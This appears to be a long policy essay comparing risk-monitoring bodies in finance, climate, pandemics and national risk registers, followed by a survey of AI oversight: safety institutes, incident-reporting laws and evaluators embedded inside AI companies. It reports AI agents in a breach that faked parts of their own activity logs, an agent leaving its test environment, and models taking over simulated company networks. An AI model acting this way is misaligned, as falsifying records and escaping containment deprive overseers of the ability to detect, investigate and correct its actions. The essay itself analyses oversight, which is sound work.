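The meaning of a "threat" has changed with the party in power. The 2019 guidance required a threat of severe damage to the broader economy, the 2023 guidance set a lower threshold, and the 2026 proposal would raise it again. Under the proposal, the council would look first at risky activities across the whole market, and would consider a single company only if that approach failed. The council argues that existing regulators usually know more about the risks, and that singling out one company can distort competition. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026), a campaign group's statement, objects that the change would weaken the council's authority over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private credit firms. According to the US Treasury, the council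 was still working on a final version in July 2026.

The proposal would also require a cost-benefit analysis that includes the likelihood of the company's failure. This is reasonable for common events but hard to apply to rare ones. If a company's collapse would cost the economy $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year when the annual chance of collapse is 1 in 1,000, but $100 million when it is 1 in 10,000. Stricter supervision that prevented the collapse and cost $300 million a year would pass the test at the first probability but not the second, and there is little evidence about which is right for a company that has never failed.

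Auditors have found signs that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) had already stopped using its power to designate companies. The charter of its designations committee requires quarterly meetings, but the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that the committee did not meet once in five years. FSOC explained that the committee had not met because nobody had selected a company for designation. This explanation is close to circular, since the committee exists partly to help consider designations.

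The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 exposed a different weakness. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and two more large banks failed within two months. The council could not have designated Silicon Valley Bank, because its designation power covers only nonbanks. In 2018, Congress had also raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the bank had about $209 billion. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed but had not forced it to fix them, so a lack of information was not the main problem.

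The council's most effective intervention may have been its threat to recommend stricter rules for money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. If the council formally recommends stricter rules, the responsible agency must adopt them or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. The council proposed such a recommendation in 2012, after the securities regulator failed to agree on reforms. The regulator passed its own reforms in 2014, and the council never had to finish the recommendation. The reforms did not prevent another run in March 2020.

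### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the EU's whole financial system, but it has no power over any company. It began work in January 2011. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and 27 of its 37 voting members come from national central banks or similar authorities.

The board can issue *warnings*, which describe a danger, and *recommendations*, which ask named authorities to take particular steps by a deadline. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), only a recommendation requires an authority to "act or explain", which means that it must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. The board monitors what happens after a warning and can follow it with a recommendation if the response is poor.

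It has limited access to data for a body with such a wide mandate. It normally receives figures from other EU agencies in a form that doesn't identify individual companies. To see one company's supervisory data, it has to explain why that company matters to the whole system, and the agency holding the data can send the request back for more justification.

The regulation protects the board well from outside influence. Members may not take instructions from any government or company, or hold jobs in the financial industry or central government. But a minority of members can prevent the board from making a warning public. Issuing a warning takes a simple majority, while publishing it takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 37 members vote, 19 can issue a warning, but 13 can block its publication.

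The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024) reviews how countries responded to the board's warnings about their housing markets. The board warned 18 countries between 2016 and 2021, and all 18 tightened their policies, for example by making banks hold more capital or limiting what people could borrow. The board later judged the response sufficient in eight countries and insufficient in ten. It sent recommendations to eight of the ten and put off a decision on Bulgaria and Croatia.

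Reported compliance with recommendations is high, but the figures are less impressive than they look because the board did the grading and its senior members wrote the review. Across 24 recommendations, authorities complied fully in 61 percent of cases, largely in 16 percent and partly in 3 percent. In the other 20 percent, they took no action but gave an explanation that the board accepted. The board has found only one outright failure to comply. Each authority also counts as a separate case, so one recommendation to 90 authorities can weigh as much as 90 recommendations to one authority.

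The same review claims that authorities sometimes act early to avoid a recommendation. This is plausible, and similar to what happened with American money market funds. But a country could also act early for other reasons, and the compliance figures do not show which reason applied.

The board's latest warning, according to ESRB's *Warnings*, concerns cyberattacks that use frontier AI models. ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) says that AI models can now turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, a task that used to take experts days or weeks. If the models also find many more flaws, banks may have to choose between leaving some unfixed and installing untested repairs. The board expects AI to help defenders too, but thinks attackers will gain more in the short to medium term.

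The ESRB moved quickly by its own standards. It raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It adopted the warning on June 25 and published it 12 days later, on July 7, whereas its 2016 housing warnings took more than two months to appear. Hugging Face disclosed its breach nine days after the ESRB published the warning.

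Because this was a warning and not a recommendation, authorities don't have to explain inaction. The most concrete step in the document came from the European Central Bank, which had asked the largest banks for action plans by October 31. It supervises those banks directly, so it was in a much better position to insist on them.

### The climate panel

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess published climate research. It doesn't collect measurements or do its own research. It cannot require anyone to provide data, but this matters much less than in finance because most climate data are public.

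Governments have more control over the IPCC's summaries than over its science. Scientists write long reports and draft a summary for policymakers. Delegates from member governments must then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists can reject wording that contradicts the full report. A government can therefore get a true statement removed or softened, but would find it very difficult to insert a false one. In Berlin in 2014, for example, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

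The procedure also gives the summaries much of their authority, since a government that has approved every line cannot easily dismiss the document later, though some still try. In 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a proposal for that year's climate conference to "welcome" the panel's report on 1.5 degrees of warming, which the 2015 Paris conference had requested. No government has a legal duty to act on the panel's findings or to explain why it has not.

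The panel has forecast warming fairly well. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of 0.2 to 0.5 degrees Celsius per decade if emissions kept growing, and the world has since warmed by about 0.2 degrees per decade. The report helped lead to the 1992 climate treaty. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 percent since 1990, so accurate monitoring and a treaty were not enough to reduce emissions.

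The survey of international arrangements *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024; first published in 2019) also finds that the main climate institutions concentrate on average outcomes and have no special procedure for a *tipping point*, such as the sudden collapse of an ice sheet. Relying on consensus may make this worse, because a frightening but uncertain outcome is easier to dispute than an average.

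### A pandemic warning three months early

The World Health Organization and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Its members included former political leaders, health officials and scientists. They could not require any government to provide data or respond to them.

In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's first annual report warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill about three months later.

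The warning was right about the type of disease and about how poorly countries had prepared, but it did not forecast COVID-19. It gave no date, and experts had been warning of an influenza pandemic for decades. It is also a poor test of whether governments listen, because even a government that acted at once could not have built laboratories or trained many nurses in three months, and the board's own targets were set for September 2020. The board itself made a fairer criticism, that governments had carried out few of the recommendations from earlier reviews.

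Preparedness was also difficult to measure. Rhodes and Kemp note that the Global Health Security Index, a private ranking published a month after the board's report, found no country fully prepared. It ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both went on to have higher COVID-19 death rates than many countries ranked below them. The index mostly measured the resources a country had available, and was much less informative about how well its leaders would use them.

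### Britain's National Risk Register

Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008 to help the government decide how to divide money between risks such as floods, terrorism and disease. Bodies that monitor only one hazard cannot help with that decision. The register is a public version of a secret assessment, and its January 2025 edition covers almost 90 risks.

For each risk, officials describe a *reasonable worst case*, a severe but plausible version of the event. They score how likely it is on a scale of 1 to 5, over the next two years for deliberate attacks and the next five for everything else. They also score several kinds of impact, such as deaths, cost and damage to essential services, and combine these impact scores into an overall level.

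| Level | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

The register gives a pandemic an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4, which means a chance of 5 to 25 percent over five years, or roughly 1 to 6 percent a year. In the worst case, half the population catches the disease and 2.5 percent of those infected die, about 840,000 people. An accident that killed 1,001 people would be at the same level for deaths, so the top of the scale, like that of the nuclear scale, groups together disasters of very different sizes. The lowest likelihood score is also too broad, because it covers both a chance of 1 in 600 and a chance of 1 in a million.

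A single scenario for each risk can also mislead planners. The 2017 edition ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest dangers, but its worst case for other new infectious diseases, the category COVID-19 later fell into, was about 100 deaths. The public inquiry that criticized Britain's focus on influenza recommended planning for a range of scenarios and creating an independent body to assess how well the country is prepared. At present, ministers decide what to publish about their own readiness. Local councils and emergency services have a legal duty to plan for emergencies in their areas, but central government has no equivalent duty to act on the register.

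### The American assessment of 2024

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defense bill. The law required the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to assess the risks that could set back civilization worldwide, first within a year and then every ten years. They also had to add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans, test that strategy in an exercise and recommend further measures to Congress.

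RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the law's deadline. It covered six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. The increase came from the four hazards that people cause or make worse, and RAND linked it to rapid technological change and weak international cooperation. The estimates for asteroids and supervolcanoes rest on a long geological record. No comparable record exists for AI or nuclear war, which are among the hazards RAND considers most likely to get worse, so the estimates for them are the least certain.

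The most visible step afterwards came in March 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to create a national risk register and shifted more responsibility for preparedness to states and local governments. The order concerns natural and hostile threats to infrastructure, a much narrower subject than the survival of civilization.

A ten-year cycle is also too slow for some of the six hazards. The geology of supervolcanoes will not change much by the mid-2030s, but RAND finished its work on AI almost two years before the breakouts of 2026. A short yearly update on the fast-changing hazards would cost little and be more useful than a complete new assessment every ten years.

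### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which from 1974 produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defense. It advised more than it monitored, because congressional committees requested most of its work. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans supervised it, which made it hard for either party to control the findings.

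The board could not protect the office's budget after Republicans won both houses in 1994. They wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending, so they stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year when it closed in September 1995. Critics had complained that its reports overlapped with other agencies' work and often arrived after the vote. The complaint about speed was fair, but the office could have changed its methods, and Congress took more than twenty years to expand similar work at GAO. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

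### Which warnings led to action

| Body | Data it can compel | Who can keep it quiet | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oversight council | Companies' data, through the Treasury's research office | The treasury secretary, on designations | Regulators, to a formal recommendation |
| European board | Other authorities' data | Just over a third of voters | Authorities that receive a recommendation |
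| Climate panel | None, but most data are public | Any government, on the summary | Nobody |
| Pandemic board | None | The two organizations that created it | Nobody |
| British register | Government departments' data | Ministers | Local services, through their duty to plan |

The warnings that led to action were mostly narrow. They went to a named authority that already had the power to act, and the body that sent them could follow with a stronger measure. Examples are the housing warnings in Europe and the American threat over money market funds. The pandemic board, by contrast, asked nearly every government for expensive preparations and had no way to follow up.

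Access to data seems to have mattered less. The American council can get more detailed information than the European board but has used its powers less. A body needs data to know what to warn about, but this comparison suggests that good information has little effect if the people in charge don't want to use it, as with the helicopter route over the Potomac.

The five bodies in the table are too few to establish which features cause action, because five features that a body either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways. The bodies also ask for very different things. A central bank can tell lenders to hold more capital within months, while preparing for a pandemic takes years of public spending, so the housing warnings might have worked even without follow-up.

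Even comparisons within the European board are uncertain. Countries responded sufficiently to 8 of 18 housing warnings (44 percent), while authorities complied fully or largely with recommendations in 77 percent of cases. The duty to explain that comes with recommendations may account for some of the difference. But the recommendations covered other subjects, and many of the authorities that received them had a representative on the board that adopted them. A better test would be to attach the duty to a random half of similar warnings, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random.

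Requiring a written reply can be justified without proof of that quality, because if replies turn out to have no effect, a few officials will have wasted only a little time. Stronger measures, such as letting a monitoring body order a shutdown, would need better evidence than these cases provide.

### Hazards that have no monitoring body

Rhodes and Kemp looked for international arrangements covering each hazard that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. They found no central body with the power to foresee such risks or coordinate the response. Some hazards have many organizations with overlapping duties, while others have almost none.

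Supervolcanoes are the clearest gap in monitoring. Rhodes and Kemp cite an estimate of about one super-eruption every 17,000 years, which would make super-eruptions well over ten times as frequent as globally catastrophic asteroid impacts. Yet asteroid monitoring has an international warning network and a strong culture of sharing data. Volcano monitoring has a voluntary network of 80 observatories in 33 countries, but no global organization has a mandate to manage the risk, countries use different alert levels, and some dangerous sites lack adequate monitoring. Scientists can also withhold new data from the shared database for two years. The difference may be partly because people can hope to deflect an asteroid but cannot stop an eruption. Early warning of an eruption would still give governments time to evacuate people and store food.

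When the survey first appeared, the biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no inspections, while the chemical weapons treaty had about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million. There were no international rules written specifically for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. No one had clear responsibility for the global effects of nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, which can damage the ecosystems people depend on for food.

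Unknown risks are harder still to monitor, because nobody can assign an organization to watch for a risk that no one has thought of. Several governments search for emerging threats, but Rhodes and Kemp found no established system for pooling their findings. They favor putting more effort into general preparedness, such as food reserves and emergency health care, which would also help with known hazards.

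The survey is most out of date on AI. In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp found that no international law directly governed the development of highly capable AI, and described the field as relying on companies and outside experts to regulate themselves. Several governments have since set up institutes to test the most advanced models.

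## Bodies that monitor AI

Almost all the bodies that monitor AI were founded after November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. They differ most in the information they can get. A few companies hold much of the best evidence about AI, including what their unreleased models can do and what their agents have done recently, unlike the temperature records behind a climate report, which anyone can check. Some monitoring bodies use only public information, and others test models that companies give them access to. Government offices in Europe and the United States have begun to receive reports that companies must file by law. Since October 2026, some evaluators have also worked inside the companies.

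### Public information

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest equivalent to the IPCC's climate assessments. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel nominated by more than 30 governments and international organizations. Governments do not have to approve it line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries, so they cannot soften the text but can disown it more easily. Time magazine reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition in 2025, declined to back the second.

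The report summarizes published research and doesn't make policy recommendations. A yearly summary of AI goes out of date quickly. This edition appeared in February, two months before an AI model first took over a simulated company network in a British government test. Bengio's team published two short updates between the first and second editions, which helps with the delay but still leaves out results that companies keep to themselves.

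The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work with broader political backing. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and to report every year without prescribing policy. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. The secretary-general proposed them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

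*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), an assessment for the World Internet Conference, notes that the panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. Governments could discuss such findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. But the panel cannot make companies hand over data, and governments do not have to respond to it.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counts events reported in the news. Software collects news articles about AI, classifies them and groups those that describe the same event. The totals therefore depend on what journalists cover. If 1,000 incidents happen every month and the press reports 5 percent of them, the monitor records 50. If a scandal then leads the press to report 15 percent, the monitor records 150, even though AI has become no more dangerous.

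Qiao and colleagues warn in a footnote that growth in the monitor's records is not the same as growth in actual incidents, but in the main text they cite "rapid growth" in incidents as evidence about the misuse of AI. The monitor is more useful for learning what kinds of harm occur than how often they occur. It also cannot record an event that nobody has made public, so it could not have picked up the Hugging Face breach before the companies disclosed it.

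### Models that companies lend for testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems. The institute can measure how fast a dangerous skill is improving because it gives similar tests to successive models.

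The institute measures hacking skill on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that these two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest network without help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on that network. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

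The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. These advantages matter less for the trend if earlier models had them too.

Nobody had a legal duty to respond to the finding. The institute is not a regulator, and it concluded only that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI's own safety framework mostly determines what happens after that rating. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so California could take OpenAI to court for violating its own. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement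 depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The British tests could add to those suspicions, although they measure a model's capabilities rather than its developer's compliance.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models under voluntary agreements. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and told it to study security risks and protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. Japan's nuclear supervisors had a similar mix of duties before Fukushima. The conflict between these duties is less dangerous at the center because it has no power to approve or forbid anything, but its findings about foreign competitors deserve an independent check.

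In September 2025, for example, the center reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the center did not need the company's permission, and other institutes can repeat the test. The British and American institutes belong to an international network that has run joint tests, and in February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to automate evaluations.

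The institutes depend on developers to voluntarily provide access to models that can't be downloaded. A company that expects a bad result can decline, or it can provide the model it plans to sell and withhold a stronger one that it uses internally. The published results therefore probably come disproportionately from the more careful companies.

### Reports that companies must file

Three offices can require reports from the developers of the most capable models, although New York's power to do so begins only in January 2027.

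| Office | What companies must send | Published or received by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Reports of serious incidents, and documents on request | Published a code of practice; received OpenAI's notice of the Hugging Face breach |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | Opened a reporting portal; first yearly summary due January 1, 2027 |
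| New York's DIGIT office | Registrations, and incident reports from January 2027 | Opened registration on November 10, 2026 |

The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of the three. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Companies that follow the code of practice send the office a safety report on each of their most capable models before release.

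A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a *qualified alert* if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model not yet classified as a systemic risk should be. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate but doesn't have to, which makes an alert more like the European Systemic Risk Board's warnings than its recommendations. Unlike the UN's experts, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information it needs that a company has not published.

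Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal through which developers and members of the public in California can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Cal OES must review the developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. Large developers must also send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These are due every three months unless the developer notifies Cal OES in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. The summaries give the state regular information about models the public cannot use, but that information comes only from the developers.

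The law does not require the office to tell the public anything about what it has received until January 1, 2027, when the first anonymized summary of incidents is due, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of the reports that agencies owe. So few companies are above the law's threshold that readers may often be able to guess which one an incident concerns, so the office will be tempted to say very little. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, which could include details that another company would need to fix the same weakness. If the office reviews an incident just after publishing a summary, the incident may not appear in one for another year.

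The Hugging Face breach may not appear because the state put it below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state consulted the office on its November recommendations. The independent testing that the Governor of California wants would give the office results to compare with the companies' own reports.

### Trusting and verifying

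The central idea of *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of November 2026, is to compare companies' claims with independent evidence. Ziosi, Scott Singer and their colleagues explain that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because the companies have most of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The researchers expect early design choices to shape how California manages AI risks for years. These choices include how to sort, or *triage*, incident reports, which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be.

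The nuclear precursor program, which screens out most reports and studies the rest closely, is a possible model for triage. California's office could first ask whether the danger is still present, then whether other companies' models are likely to share the weakness, and it could answer both questions without estimating how many people might have died. A report about an agent that left its test environment could wait a few days if engineers had already stopped the agent. A report about a method of disabling safeguards on several companies' models would need attention sooner, even if nobody had used the method yet.

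The study also illustrates how few specialists there are. One member of its writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. An office that competes with AI companies for the same people will have trouble hiring staff who can verify what those companies tell it.

New York's office is the newest. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's financial regulator and made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect, so the office will know which companies to expect reports from. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*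 (2026), a blog post that quotes the statute, notes that incident reports will be exempt from the state's public-records law, as they are in California. A new unit that the attorney general announced on November 17 will handle part of the enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but it can also prevent states from sharing what they learn. California's law lets the office pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to try this because DIGIT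 is part of a financial regulator. California might still need to change its law before it could share its own reports.

After an incident is reported, someone also has to investigate it. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. This gap matters in cases like the Hugging Face breach, where the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. If a company deletes the original records after a month, perhaps to save storage, investigators may never find out which entries were false. Requiring companies to preserve the logs once an incident comes to light would cost little compared with the investigation.

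### What New York's office will not see

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the New York law applies to the wrong part of the industry for some risks. The law covers developers based on how much computation they use for training, but an agent's danger also depends on how much it can do without permission, which tools it has and where people use it. For example, a model with access to a company's bank passwords is much more dangerous than the same model without them.

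Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because people run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot observe incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. The victims of such a worm and the companies that host their systems would be the first to notice it. Matias and Zhang therefore propose making reporting easier and collecting reports from everyone involved in putting a model into use.

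That would fill a gap, but it would also bring in many more reports from people who know little about the model involved. A hospital may know that its scheduling software failed without knowing which company's model it used. Matias and Zhang also want common standards for reporting and analyzing incidents. These would probably have to come first, because an office with a handful of staff cannot sort thousands of reports that describe incidents differently.

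### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who relies on a company's reports and borrowed models sees only what the company has chosen to write down or hand over. One who works inside the company can also read internal messages, ask engineers what went wrong and look for things the company has not noticed. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. OpenAI described its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

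| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto their reports | Each organization publishes independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

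Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. The power to request a delay may matter as much as the power to redact, because a finding published three months late may be about a model the company has already replaced.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom American bank supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there and their agency can order a bank to fix what they find, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order it to do anything. METR's staff can, however, publish their findings, which bank examiners generally have to keep secret. Evaluators with METR's rights could have told Silicon Valley Bank's depositors about the problems that its supervisors had left unfixed, though a public warning about a bank can itself start a run.

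In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. A monitor who spends every day with an AI company's engineers for a long time may likewise come to share their assumptions, or may not want to lose access that few outsiders have. Rotating monitors regularly would reduce this risk, but few people are qualified. METR already works inside both companies, which lets it compare them, but anything it tends to overlook could be missed at two of the leading developers at once.

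METR's public verdicts have not been especially deferential so far. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

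Readers could not examine the withheld examples, but they could at least learn that those examples made the findings worse. An evaluator's contract should protect its right to disclose this. Without that protection, a company could remove the most worrying evidence as confidential and leave a report that looked reassuring, even if every remaining sentence was true.

These arrangements are all still voluntary. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A law could keep the useful parts of the present agreements, such as the right to publish, and require companies to give evaluators access.

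### An assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference assessment by Qiao and colleagues examines how well governments, rather than companies, have prepared for AI risks. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing that grew out of an annual meeting backed by the Chinese government. Two of the project's three leaders work at institutions in Beijing and the third at Cambridge, and the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. Contributors included researchers from Europe and elsewhere, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which develop AI models. These companies helped with a study of regulation they might be subject to, though none of these connections makes the findings wrong.

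The researchers scored 22 indicators in six areas:

- institutions and organization;
- technical safety and evaluation;
- verification and compliance;
- monitoring, early warning and response;
- accountability, including responsibility for agents, open models and supply chains;
- international coordination and capacity building.

For each indicator, the researchers asked a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents and whether the law covers near misses. They used public evidence up to August 31, 2026. The answers put the country in one of five tiers for that indicator, and the top two count as "relatively stable arrangements". The researchers chose not to calculate overall scores or rank the countries.

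| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries where it was relatively stable |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards | About 40% |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About one-quarter |
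| Controlling how AI is deployed | About one-fifth |

Fewer than 30 percent of 24 countries means seven at most. Most of these governments can therefore publish a list of AI risks, but few have a reliable way to learn about an actual failure. Incident reporting is weaker than risk monitoring in this assessment partly because a government can score well on monitoring with risk inventories, periodic reports and public warnings, which it can produce without new information from companies.

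The method can miss a confidential system that works well, because a "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence. California and New York both keep their incident reports from the public, so the American score could be too low. The method can also score a country too high, because state and provincial laws can count toward its result. California's SB 53 could improve the American score for incident reporting although, in the state's view, the law did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

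For several indicators, the researchers required records of a real investigation, exercise or response, not just a law. This makes the assessment more demanding than Schrepel's study of what European laws provide for. But a record of one response is weak evidence of how a government would cope with a much larger incident, just as high scores on the Global Health Security Index did not predict a good response to COVID-19.

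Comparisons between rich and poor countries are less reliable than the overall findings. The sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and only three with lower incomes, so a change in one country could move the last group's result on any indicator by 33 percentage points. Incident reporting is weak even among the other 21 countries, at most seven of which had a stable system.
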